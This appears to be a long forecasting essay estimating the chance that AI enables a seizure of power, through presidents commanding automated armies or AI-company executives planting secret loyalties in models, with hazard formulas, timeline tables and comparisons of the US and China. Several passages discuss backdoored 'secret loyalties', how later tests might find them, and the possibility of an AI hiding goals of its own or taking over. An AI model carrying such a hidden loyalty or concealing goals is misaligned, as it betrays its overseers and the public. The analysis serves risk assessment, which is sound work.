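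The evidence on diffusion is mixed. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists an October score of 55 for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro on an index of AI ability, two points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi's developer promised to publish the model's weights, which would let anyone with enough hardware run it. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, relays Peter Wildeford's point that AI companies also have stronger models they have not released. Public scores can therefore understate how far ahead a company's insiders are.

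### Why the army may lag years behind the laboratory

A later post by thezvi, *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the time until AI has a given capability from the time until it affects the physical world, and both from the *point of no return*, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. For a president, the window opens only once AI affects the physical world. An army that wants a new AI system has to find the money, test the system, connect it to older equipment and decide who may give it orders. Robots that replace soldiers also have to be built. Ministries face similar delays, and the law may require an official's signature even when AI has done all the work.

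AI companies avoid most of these obstacles, but even their use of AI seems to lag behind its benchmark scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on benchmarks, including those of METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI can complete. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. If AI companies' use of AI lags behind the benchmarks, armed forces' use will probably lag further behind.

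The lag could also shrink. A war or an arms race might push an army to skip its usual testing, and AI that can do engineering might speed up robot production. An executive who could hijack existing weapons with software alone would not have to wait for procurement. Suppose AI that can do all office work arrives in 2028 and the army takes four more years to automate its decisive units. The president's window would then open in 2032, but the executive's might have opened in 2028.

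### What forecasters expected in late 2026

The available forecasts predict milestones that come before the window opens, rather than the opening itself. The most detailed come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved director Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. The large change came on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI would probably surpass human AI researchers in 2027.

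The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey of AI experts and of people with strong records at predicting world events, reports much later dates. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares the survey's definition of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) with those of other forecasters, and notes that the investor Nathan Benaich's prediction of "AGI 2027" has no definition. Nobody could tell whether that prediction had come true, so nobody could use it to date the window. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger form of general AI.

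| Forecast, all from 2026 | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April | *Automated Coder*: a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| AI Futures Project, August | *Superhuman AI Researcher*: a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
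| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June | AGI: beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a human | 2050 (experts' median, if AGI is recognised before 2100) |
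| Metaculus, July | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |

The 2050 median is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel's median probability for that condition was 80 percent. Half of that implies only about a 40 percent chance that AGI arrives by 2050.

The November change rests mainly on one report. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that its AI was improving about twice as fast as in earlier years, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert these estimates into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

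Lifland and colleagues then projected the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when limited to runs that match the 1.7 figure. They also cite a simple model by Davidson that reaches superintelligence in about a year, assuming that better software alone can sustain runaway progress. Several of these methods draw on the same evidence from Anthropic, so their close agreement is weaker support than it looks.

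Outsiders can't fully check that evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important parts as proprietary. It also reports that most people in AI safety still expect extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months. thezvi puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent.

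The survey's later date is also somewhat doubtful. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. His scores cover what AI can do, but the president's window also depends on where governments use it. On this evidence, the company route could open as early as 2028, while the military route seems unlikely to open before the early 2030s.

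### From an opening date to a calendar probability

Suppose q_t is the chance that the window opens at time t, h is the annual hazard while it is open, L is its length in years and D is the deadline. The probability of a seizure by the deadline is

P(by D) = Σ q_t · (1 − e^(−h · min(L, D − t)))

The sum runs over every opening date before the deadline. The term min(L, D − t) is the number of years of exposure before the deadline, which is the whole window unless the deadline comes before the window closes.

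The table applies this to the end of 2035. It assumes a five-year window with a hazard of 0.021 a year, which gives a 10 percent risk over the full five years. The chances of the window opening are invented for illustration.

| Window opens at the start of | Chance | Years of exposure by end of 2035 | Risk in those years | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 15% | 5 | 10.0% | 1.5% |
| 2030 | 20% | 5 | 10.0% | 2.0% |
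| 2032 | 15% | 4 | 8.1% | 1.2% |
| 2034 | 10% | 2 | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| After 2035, or never | 40% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | | 5.1% |

A window that opens in 2034 is as dangerous as the others, but only two of its five years fall before the deadline. Multiplying the 60 percent chance of an opening by the full 10 percent risk gives 6 percent, which is too high because it includes risk from after the deadline.

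The same assumptions therefore give three different probabilities of a seizure, so two forecasters who quote 10 and 5 percent may agree with each other. The probability is 10 percent given that the window occurs and runs its full length, 8.5 percent by the end of 2035 given that the window opens by then, and 5.1 percent by the end of 2035 with no condition.

A five-year window that opens by the start of 2031 will finish by the end of 2035, so the estimate for a 2035 deadline is the same whether the window opens in 2028 or 2030. The opening date would matter a lot for a 2030 deadline, and it matters a great deal to anyone trying to prepare.

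The sum includes only seizures during the window. If the question covers democratic breakdowns of every kind from the start of 2027, the corrected American hazard of 0.0025 also applies to the years outside the window, which raises the total from 5.1 to 6.7 percent.

The window's length is also uncertain. If it closes at a constant rate c per year, the chance of a seizure before it closes is h / (h + c). With an average length of five years, c is 0.2 and this chance is 9.5 percent, close to the 10 percent for a fixed five years. Uncertainty about the length therefore matters little here, as long as the average is right.

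The hazard may also depend on when the window opens. An early opening is more likely in a world with an arms race and weak regulation, and those conditions would raise the risk whatever the opening date. If windows that open before 2032 had twice the hazard, the probability by 2035 would rise to 8.3 percent. This would not show that delaying the window makes it safer, because a conditional forecast does not isolate the effect of the condition. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes the same problem with asking how the economy would do if the Democrats won an election. A delay that did not end the arms race might not lower the hazard.

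### Would slowing AI down shorten the window?

The pauses of 2026 were brief compared with a window measured in years. In August, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. In September, it announced a wider pause until it had more safeguards, according to the Associated Press. By late November, it was releasing new models again, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

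The proposals for slowing down are much more ambitious. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, reports that an earlier plan from the same group would postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues for slowing down now, until there is enough security and governance to slow down more later. He fears that AI systems themselves will take over, but tighter security could also stop an insider from giving a model a secret loyalty.

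The case for a slowdown is that safeguards depend on slow human work, such as passing laws and training inspectors. If those safeguards will be ready in 2034 whatever happens to AI, delaying the window's opening from 2029 to 2031 shortens it from five years to three.

A slowdown can also prolong the exposure. If it comes after one person commands an automated force, it may keep the country at its most vulnerable stage for longer and delay the AI that courts and auditors need to defend themselves. If a pause covers only releases and companies can still use their best models internally, it would widen the gap between insiders and everyone else. Legislators might also spend the extra time waiting for a clearer sign of danger, so safeguards may not come any sooner.

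The next table shows what happens in the example if a slowdown delays every opening by two years.

| Effect of the slowdown | Risk given that the window occurs | Probability by end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 10% | 5.1% |
| Opens two years later, still lasts five years | 10% | 3.7% |
| Opens two years later, lasts three years | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| Opens two years later, lasts seven years | 14% | 4.0% |

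These figures assume that risk builds up steadily while the window is open, which may be wrong. In the last row, the probability by 2035 falls even though the window is more dangerous overall, because much of the risk now comes after 2035. To judge a slowdown, a forecaster should therefore look at the risk if the window occurs, and at whether the slowdown changes the chance that it occurs.

A slowdown seems more likely to shorten the window than to lengthen it if it comes while people still do most of an army's work and governments use the time to build safeguards. This benefit shrinks as armies automate, and a slowdown that begins after the window has opened could easily raise the total risk.

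## Is the window a period of steady risk or a single opportunity?

Most of the estimates so far assume that risk builds up steadily while the window is open. The danger might instead come from a few decisions by a few people, in which case the window's length would matter much less.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have been the first to distinguish state risks from step risks, for threats to humanity as a whole. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines a *state risk* as one that comes from being in a particular state, so it grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A *step risk* comes from moving to a new state and generally does not depend on how long the move takes. The article gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, but it is discussing threats to humanity's survival, which does not settle how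 a seizure of power would work.

### How many chances are there?

On the steady view, opportunities to seize power keep arising. Elections end in dispute, emergencies give presidents new powers, and after one plotter fails, others can still try. Damage may also accumulate. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden, decisive AI catastrophe with one that builds up through many smaller disruptions, each of which weakens society further. Incumbent takeovers often look like the second kind. If this erosion raised the annual hazard by half each year, a hazard that started at 1 percent would give a 12 percent risk over five years and 68 percent over ten.

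The opposing view starts from the fact that a country automates its army only once. Davidson told AXRP that by the time AI runs the whole government and army, its designers will have determined, intentionally or not, whom it would support in a constitutional crisis. If the AI obeys the president, the decisive moment comes when the president first commands it. Further years add little risk if it instead obeys the law and nobody can easily change that.

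In this *one-shot framing*, a few people each get a chance to seize power. If there are n chances, and each has a probability q of being taken and succeeding, then

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Two independent attempts to seize power, each with a 5 percent chance of success, give a total risk of 9.75 percent, whether they come a month or a decade apart. If the attempts have different chances of success, the chance that nobody succeeds is still the product of their separate chances of failure. A president with a 6 percent chance of success and two company executives with 2 percent each give a total risk of 9.7 percent.

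If new opportunities arrive at random at a rate of r per year, the single-opportunity formula becomes the steady-risk formula, with an annual hazard of q · r. The two framings therefore differ on whether the number of opportunities, n, increases with the length of the window. For presidents it partly does, because any five-year window includes at least one scheduled inauguration and so parts of at least two terms.

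*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) studies a similar question about technologies that could end civilisation. In one model, the hazard depends on the level of technology, so faster progress lowers the total risk by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level. The paper also considers risk from a series of dangerous experiments, where faster progress may change only when the experiments happen. A passage by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), adds that faster progress increases the total risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments.

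One formula covers all three cases. Say that automating a country takes N steps at a speed of v steps a year, and that the annual hazard is c · v^k, where c and k are constants. The transition lasts N/v years, so the cumulative hazard is

H = c · N · v^(k−1)

If a transition carries a 10 percent risk, doubling its speed lowers the risk to 5.1 percent if k is 0 (steady risk), leaves it at 10 percent if k is 1 (a fixed number of chances) and raises it to 19 percent if k is 2. The last case could arise if courts and auditors can handle only one crisis at a time.

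### Davidson's two steps

Davidson's 10 percent estimate for the United States, from his August 2025 interview, treats the window as a single opportunity. He gave no deadline, so the estimate is neither an annual hazard nor a five-year probability.

When his interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked for his reasons, he said it was fairly likely that only a few companies would build superintelligent AI, that the government could take control of how it is used, that little would restrain the companies' chief executives, and that those executives would want somewhat more power. He thought two further steps were less likely, and suggested 40 percent for each. An executive would have to do something egregious, such as planting a secret loyalty, before the world had put checks in place, and the plan would then have to work. He added that the probabilities for the company and government routes should perhaps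 be added together.

Multiplying the two steps gives 16 percent. Two independent routes at 16 percent each give 1 − 0.84², or 29 percent. Both figures are higher than Davidson's 10 percent, but the conditions he called fairly likely could account for the difference. If there are four conditions and each has an 89 percent chance given the others, they reduce 16 percent to 10. Davidson did not do this calculation. He gave the 10 percent first and the steps afterwards, so the steps are better read as a rough check on his intuition than as its source.

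Small changes in the probability of each step change the product a lot. Two steps at 30 percent each give 9 percent, and two at 50 percent each give 25 percent.

The multiplication is correct only if the second 40 percent is the chance of success *given that someone tries*. Davidson's wording suggests he meant this, in which case the steps need not be independent. A forecaster who instead uses the chance that a plan would work for a randomly chosen executive will usually underestimate the result, because people try more often when they expect to succeed. For example, in half of all possible futures a plan might work 70 percent of the time and executives might try it 70 percent of the time, while in the other half both figures are 10 percent. Each step still averages 40 percent, but the chance of a successful attempt is 25 percent instead of 16. If the two rates of trying were swapped, because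 the most reckless executives tried in the least promising futures, the chance would be 7 percent.

Dependence between the two routes matters less. If a shared cause concentrated all the risk in half of the possible futures, the combined probability would be 27 percent instead of 29. It would fall to 16 percent only if the two routes always succeeded or failed together.

A larger problem is that Davidson's steps describe the company route, so we cannot simply apply them to the president. A company executive needs to hide the loyalty. As Davidson notes, a president can act openly and claim a legitimate reason at each stage, which leaves no secret to discover, but the president needs the army to automate first. The 29 percent figure therefore depends on the undefended assumption that two very different routes have the same chance of success.

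### Does splitting an event into steps bias the estimate?

Splitting the estimate into steps or routes can push it either way. Forecasters may be reluctant to write down 99 percent even for something almost certain, and the shortfalls compound when every step has to happen. If ten steps should each get 99 percent but get 90, their combined probability is 35 percent instead of 90. Adding alternative routes can raise the estimate too far. If ten far-fetched routes should each get 0.1 percent but get 2, the probability that at least one occurs is 18 percent instead of 1.

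Davidson's estimate avoids most of this because it has two steps and two routes. The stages it doesn't estimate separately probably matter more. His second step includes spreading the loyalty into military systems, getting it past the army's tests, using it to take control, and keeping control afterwards. If these are separate hurdles, an overall 40 percent chance requires about an 80 percent chance at each, which seems generous given the technical obstacles he himself describes.

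Other omissions make the estimate too low. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a group might build its own armed force instead of subverting the existing one, and neither step covers a coup by military officers. He also thinks it could be enough for 10 percent of the army's AI to be secretly loyal to a plotter if the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Because some omissions raise the estimate and others lower it, the 16 percent for the company route could easily be too high or too low by a factor of two.

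### How a deadline changes the plotter's choice

The value of q may change as the window nears its end. The theory of *commitment problems*, in which two sides would both gain from a deal but cannot trust each other to keep it, gives a reason to expect more attempts then. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, developed it mainly for wars between states. (He is not the Powell of the coup data.)

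In his model, two sides divide a stream of benefits, and either can use force to secure a share, though force destroys part of the total. Side 2 is strong now but expects side 1 to become stronger. The two sides are sure to fail to reach a peaceful settlement if

δ · M₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

B is the value of all present and future benefits. M₁ and M₂ are what each side could secure by force, and δ is the weight on the next period, which is slightly below 1 for patient people. The left-hand side measures how much stronger side 1 is about to become. The right-hand side is what the two sides would save by not fighting.

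A president who commands an automated army may have reason to seize power before inspectors bring the army under control. If a seizure would succeed 60 percent of the time now and would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the president can expect 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent of the total. Once the inspectors are in place, a seizure would succeed only 20 percent of the time, and the president's opponents could expect 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, from using force. They might promise the president half of everything in return for restraint, but they would have no reason to keep the promise later. The president can count on at most 36 percent in the long run, which is less than 48 percent, so a patient president who cares only about this share will act now.

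Rivals can make each other act sooner. If whoever strikes first wins 65 percent of the time and fighting destroys a fifth of what is at stake, each side expects 52 percent of the original total from striking first. No peaceful division can give both sides that much. A president and a company executive who feared each other might therefore both move early, even if neither had planned to.

A model by Acemoglu and Robinson gives some support for applying this to coups. *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, a later survey by Powell, describes the model. The rich overthrow a government of the poor during a recession, when they have less to lose from a coup. The government would promise low taxes to prevent the coup, but the rich know that the promise will not outlast the recession.

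The same survey also gives reasons for caution. The shift in power has to be larger than everything the two sides would save by not fighting, which Powell admits may seem implausible. People who see a shift coming can often offset it by spending more on their own strength. His strongest statistical evidence comes from American state politics, where parties make their policies harder to reverse when they expect to lose power, but he considers this evidence of limited relevance where institutions are weak.

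However, AI could produce unusually rapid shifts in power. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the first company to automate its research might have no close rival for a year. An executive in that position would know the advantage was about to disappear.

### When a closing window deters

Under the earlier rule for when a plotter acts, an attempt can become either more or less likely late in the window. The general in that example valued success at 10, failure at −10 and his present post at 2, so he needed a 60 percent chance of success. If he could also wait for a better moment, staying put might be worth 5 to him, and he would need 75 percent. Once he can no longer wait, the requirement falls back to 60 percent, which makes a late attempt more likely. But if rivals are about to get equally good AI and could soon remove him, success might be worth only 4. He would then need an 86 percent chance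 and would probably stay at his post.

An executive who has planted a secret loyalty in a model has reason to act soon, because it could be discovered later. Davidson points out that someone could invent a better test five years later, run it on a stored copy of the model and find the loyalty. If the chance of discovery were 20 percent each year, the loyalty would have only about a one in three chance of staying hidden for five years. That risk may also deter an executive who hasn't yet planted one.

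Another deterrent, Filan said, is that an executive who can hide a loyalty in an AI should worry that the AI is hiding goals of its own. Even an executive who is 95 percent confident that it isn't would be taking a 1 in 20 chance of handing it control. Davidson replied that a company already willing to sell the system widely has accepted most of that risk. But he agreed that a plotter would probably have to spread the AI faster than rivals spread theirs, and that worry about hidden goals would discourage this.

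A deadline should cause more attempts to seize power when the plotter is ready and expects to keep it, and fewer when the plot needs more time or its gains would not last. Powell's theory concerns large, rapid shifts in power, so a government introducing safeguards is more likely to provoke an attempt by setting a sudden inspection date than by phasing in controls, but gradual controls leave the window open for longer.

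### A hazard that peaks

These incentives suggest a steady background risk for as long as the window lasts, with a peak while the opportunity is best. The hazard at time t is then

h(t) = h₀ + K · f(t)

where h₀ is the background hazard, f is a curve with an area of 1 that rises and falls within the window, and K is the total hazard that the peak adds. If the window lasts L years, the probability of a seizure is

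P = 1 − (1 − q) · e^(−h₀L), where q = 1 − e^(−K)

If K is zero, only the steady hazard remains. If h₀ is zero and the peak is very narrow, the result is a single opportunity with probability q. Several narrow, equally sized peaks give the formula with n chances.

The table compares three versions that all give a 10 percent probability over five years. In the mixed version, half of the cumulative hazard comes from the peak.

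| Length of the window | Steady hazard only | Half steady, half peak | Peak only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 5.1% | 7.6% | 10% |
| 5 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 years | 19% | 15% | 10% |

For windows of 2.5 to 10 years, the steady-risk and single-opportunity models give probabilities that differ by at most a factor of about two. The difference is much larger for a window of a few months, where the steady-risk model gives almost no risk and the single-opportunity model still gives 10 percent.

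Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) offer an economic reason why a hazard might rise and then fall. As a society grows richer from new technology, it can afford to give up more consumption for safety, and eventually its precautions outweigh the new dangers. They conclude in this revised version of their paper that if some risky technology already exists, the rate of progress that minimises total risk is usually above zero. But this requires safeguards to keep up. The 2024 version includes an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and speeding up everything else turns a survivable risk into certain catastrophe. Laws and inspections may well improve on such a schedule, so trying to get through the most dangerous period faster is a poor strategy unless oversight can also speed up.

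The peak also affects how to interpret quiet years. Suppose the 10 percent risk lies entirely in a peak centred on the middle of the third year, with about two-thirds of it within that year. Only about a sixth of the risk, or 1.7 percentage points, would come in the first two years. If nothing had happened by then, the remaining risk would still be 8.5 percent, compared with 6.1 percent under a steady hazard. The risk would almost disappear once the peak had passed, whereas a steady hazard would continue until the window closed.

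### What evidence would favour one framing?

For one country, the way the military hands control to machines is more informative than the timing of actual seizures, which can't settle the question because there might be only one or none. If one contract or order puts most automated units under a single command, the window resembles a single opportunity. A steady hazard fits better if each service automates separately over many years, with its own officers and suppliers.

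The answer also depends on the number of strong AI developers. A year with one leading project would favour the one-shot framing for the company route. With several equal competitors, more people would have a chance to seize power, but each might be less likely to succeed because their systems could check one another. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a military robot while another company's AI could shut it down.

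Ordinary coups tend to recur, so a hazard rate suits them. A failed AI-enabled attempt would be the most useful evidence of whether AI-enabled attempts would recur too. If it led governments to impose strict controls within months, there would probably be no second chance. If investigations stalled and the same people kept their access, the risk would continue, and the forecaster should use a steady or rising hazard rate.

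Until such evidence appears, the two main routes should be modelled differently. A company executive's best chance probably depends on a short lead over rivals, so it is reasonable to model that route as one or two opportunities. A president's power over the courts and the army can grow over a whole term and pass to a successor, so the model for that route also needs a background hazard, with a peak when the army's decisive units come under automated command.

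## How do the risks in the few leading AI states combine?

Only two or three states are likely to lead in AI, and a usurper in one of them could do far more with AI than a usurper in a country that buys it from abroad. A global forecast therefore has to combine the risks in those few states rather than average over some 190 countries, because the average would mostly reflect countries that don't lead in AI.

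Coups are concentrated in a few countries. At the world rate of attempts, South Africa would have had about three since 1950, but *Coups and regimes* counts none. The world average also hardly changes when the risk rises in the leading states. If AI raised the annual hazard of a seizure of power tenfold in two of them, from 0.0025 to 0.025, the average over 190 countries would rise by only about 0.0002. The probability of at least one successful coup somewhere in the world is no more useful, because at about three a year it is practically 100 percent over five years.

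### At least one, all, or the one that matters most

A forecaster might want the probability of a seizure of power in at least one leading state, in all of them, or in the state that matters most. The probability of at least one is the right figure for someone concerned about the people who would live under the new ruler, because a seizure in any of these states would be a disaster for them. The probability for all of them matters to someone who hopes that a great power with working checks could contain a dictator in another. If one state's AI is so far ahead that its ruler could dictate terms to every other state, that state's risk matters most.

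Davidson drew a similar distinction when he spoke to Filan. A dictatorship in a small country is terrible from a humanitarian point of view, but someone who cares mainly about who controls the far future, including resources in space, would worry much less about it, because the United States and perhaps China would take nearly everything. Davidson considers the United States the most important case. Davidson and colleagues add that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to begin with a coup in the United States, or in whichever country leads on AI.

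Even without knowing how the risks are connected, we can put limits on the answer. For two states A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Suppose two leading AI states each have a 5 percent risk of a seizure of power. If a seizure in one rules out a seizure in the other, the chance of at least one is 10 percent and the chance of both is zero. If the two seizures always happen together, both chances are 5 percent.

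| Two states at 5% each | Never together | Independent | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10% | 9.75% | 5% |
| Both | 0% | 0.25% | 5% |

The connection can therefore halve the chance that at least one state falls, but it can also make the chance that both fall twenty times what it would be if the risks were independent. With three states at 5 percent each, the chance that at least one falls is between 5 and 15 percent, and the chance that all three fall is between 0 and 5 percent. If the risks were independent, the chance that all three fall would be about 1 in 8,000.

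### What counts as a seizure in China?

The American hazards do not apply to China, because the event of concern there is different. China has no democracy to break down, and Powell and Thyne count only attempts to overthrow the chief executive. If a Chinese leader used AI to make his own position permanent, it would count as neither a democratic breakdown nor a coup attempt, so both kinds of record give this event a hazard of zero by definition.

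One way to define the event is by the signs of personal rule that political scientists already track. *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* lists several, including a dictator's personal control over the security apparatus and appointments to high office, appointments based only on loyalty, and military purges.

By some of these signs, much of the event has already happened in China. Victor Shih, director of the 21st Century China Center at UC San Diego, described Xi Jinping's rise in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Xi Jinping's paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. Members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body, used to debate policy as formal equals and sometimes overruled the general secretary. Most decisions have since moved to groups in which Xi outranks almost everyone, and Shih thinks nobody dares to disagree with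 Xi. Xi also purges officials who stall.

AI could make autocratic rule in China permanent, so the natural baseline is the rate at which autocratic leaders lose power, which AI might lower. At the historical average of about 14 percent a year, a leader would have roughly a 50 percent chance of losing power within five years. This is probably far too high for Xi, who has ruled since 2012 through a dominant party.

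Estimates of how much AI could protect an autocrat by preventing coups also differ. *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* (Jonathan Powell, 2014) cites Svolik's finding that more than two-thirds of authoritarian regimes end through coups. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* attributes only about a third of leaders' exits to coups. The higher figure probably leaves out rulers who died in office or stepped down under the rules. If the higher figure is right, eliminating coups and changing nothing else would triple the average time in power, instead of lengthening it by half.

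Davidson thinks China and Russia are at very high risk of an executive coup in the long run, because their leaders have already completed at least half of the steps toward one, but he gives no number. He expects that refusing to sell AI to such countries would only delay the problem, since China will build its own and can sell it to other autocracies.

Shih's account gives some reason for doubt. He says Chinese leaders fear that someone, possibly inside the Party, will use AI to usurp the Party's power, so they consider the ability to stop AI as important as the AI itself. He bases this partly on a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier responsible for cybersecurity. Shih expects the Party to put people with the power to stop AI in every agency and company that uses it. He is almost certain that the AI company DeepSeek already has such a team.

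These brakes would hinder an ambitious executive or a rival official much more than Xi, who heads the cybersecurity commission and trusts Ding a great deal. Shih's evidence therefore supports a low estimate of the chance of a company takeover in China but does little to weaken Davidson's worry about the leader. The brakes might also fail. *China won't win the AI race*, a forum post that builds on Shih's interview, raises the possibility that officials under pressure to win the race would ignore a problem to avoid being labelled troublemakers.

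Combining the risk of entrenchment in China with the risk of a seizure of power in the United States can mislead, because they are different events and entrenchment in China may be much more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster puts Chinese entrenchment at 30 percent and an American seizure at 3 percent. However the two are correlated, the chance of at least one is between 30 and 33 percent, almost all of it from China, and the chance of both is at most 3 percent.

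To estimate the risk in whichever state leads in AI, the forecaster also needs each state's chance of leading. If the chances are 80 percent for the United States and 20 percent for China, and each state's risk is the same whether or not it leads, the combined risk is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 30%, or 8.4 percent. About 70 percent of this comes from the case in which China leads. The chances of leading are hard to estimate. The same forum post puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but the best public Chinese models in late 2026 scored close to the American ones.

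### A shock that hits both states

A *common-shock model* gives each state a hazard of its own and adds a shared hazard for events that would bring about a seizure in both. Let a and b be the states' own cumulative hazards over the window and s the shared one. Then

P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−(a + b + s))

P(both) = 1 − e^(−(a + s)) − e^(−(b + s)) + e^(−(a + b + s))

If two states each have a hazard of 0.03 of their own and share a hazard of 0.02 from a shock that would hit both, each has a total hazard of 0.05, or a 4.9 percent risk of a seizure of power. The chance of a seizure in at least one state is 7.7 percent, and the chance of a seizure in both is 2.1 percent. If the two risks were the same size but independent, these figures would be 9.5 and 0.24 percent. The shared shock makes a double seizure almost nine times as likely, but it makes at least one seizure less likely because the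 two seizures more often happen together.

The next table keeps each state's total at 0.05 and varies how much of it is shared.

| Shared hazard | At least one | Both | Chance for one state if the other has a seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 0.24% | 4.9% |
| 0.01 | 8.6% | 1.1% | 24% |
| 0.02 | 7.7% | 2.1% | 42% |
| 0.04 | 5.8% | 3.9% | 81% |
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 100% |

A shared shock is unlikely to cause a seizure of power in both states every time. Suppose instead that the shock has a hazard of 0.04 and causes a seizure in each state half the time, independently. Each state's total hazard is still 0.05, but only a quarter of the shocks cause seizures in both, so the effective shared hazard is 0.01 and the chance of seizures in both states falls to 1.1 percent.

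### Do seizures of power spread?

One seizure could also cause another. This *contagion* does not change the chance of at least one seizure, because it begins only after the first. Suppose two states each have a hazard of 0.01 a year for five years. A seizure in one would have to multiply the other's hazard by ten to give the same 2.1 percent chance of seizures in both as in the common-shock example.

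*Are Coups Really Contagious?* (Miller, Joseph and Ohl, 2018) estimated nearly 1.2 million models with different control variables, time lags and links between countries, such as trade. The results clearly undercut the idea that coups spread from one country to another. Miller, Joseph and Ohl did find robust evidence that protests and transitions to democracy spread, but they think the mechanisms that spread events with mass participation are unlikely to work for violence led by elites. They also argue that earlier studies could not distinguish contagion from shocks that hit several countries at once, or from coup-prone countries being close together.

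The lack of contagion on average could be due to opposing effects that cancel out. Beardsley and Koga, in *The Spatial Dependence of Coups*, argue that rulers and plotters both respond to a coup next door. It might encourage the plotters while prompting the ruler to take precautions. Gassebner and colleagues argue that neighbours also matter because democratic governments have an incentive not to support a new junta nearby, which makes a coup less attractive.

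Shared shocks may explain more of the spread of democracy than they seem to. In *A Two-Step Theory and Test of Democratic Waves*, Houle, Kayser and Xiang (2014) studied 125 autocracies between 1875 and 2004. They analysed the fall of a dictatorship, including irregular removals of its leader, separately from what replaced it. Economic crises explained when dictatorships fell, and democratic neighbours made it more likely that a democracy followed. They also used rainfall, which politics cannot affect, to check that economic crises were causing the political ones and not the reverse.

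A shared shock can destabilize several governments at once, as happened in Latin America in the 1980s. Many governments there had borrowed heavily from Western banks. When the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 1979, several could no longer refinance their debts, and rulers ran short of money to buy off opponents. Twelve transitions to democracy followed in the region by 1986. Because the same rise in interest rates had hit many of these countries, the timing of the transitions alone doesn't show that each country was copying the last.

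Great powers also affect how strong such connections are. Caruso and colleagues (2019) find that military regimes in Africa clustered geographically only after 1989. They suggest that during the Cold War, African governments' ties to their superpower patrons outweighed regional influences. A correlation estimated in one international order may therefore be wrong for the next.

### Great powers and the 1930s

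The leading AI states are great powers, so research on shifts in power among such states may be more relevant than research on the influence of neighbours. Gunitsky, in *From Shocks to Waves* (2014), finds that abrupt shifts in power among leading states explain the twentieth century's waves of democracy, fascism and communism, even after accounting for domestic conditions and the influence of neighbours. A rising power can impose its system by force, win clients through trade and aid, or attract imitators by appearing to succeed.

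The fascist wave of the 1930s is the closest precedent for several countries losing their freedom at once. The Great Depression discredited the American system, while Germany's recovery gave the Nazi model prestige abroad. Reviewing Gunitsky's later book in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, 2019), Lascurettes was initially sceptical that this was a shift in power, since Germany never overtook the United States. He found the evidence for the Nazi model's prestige compelling, but still wondered whether a slump is as strong a case of such a shift as victory in a world war.

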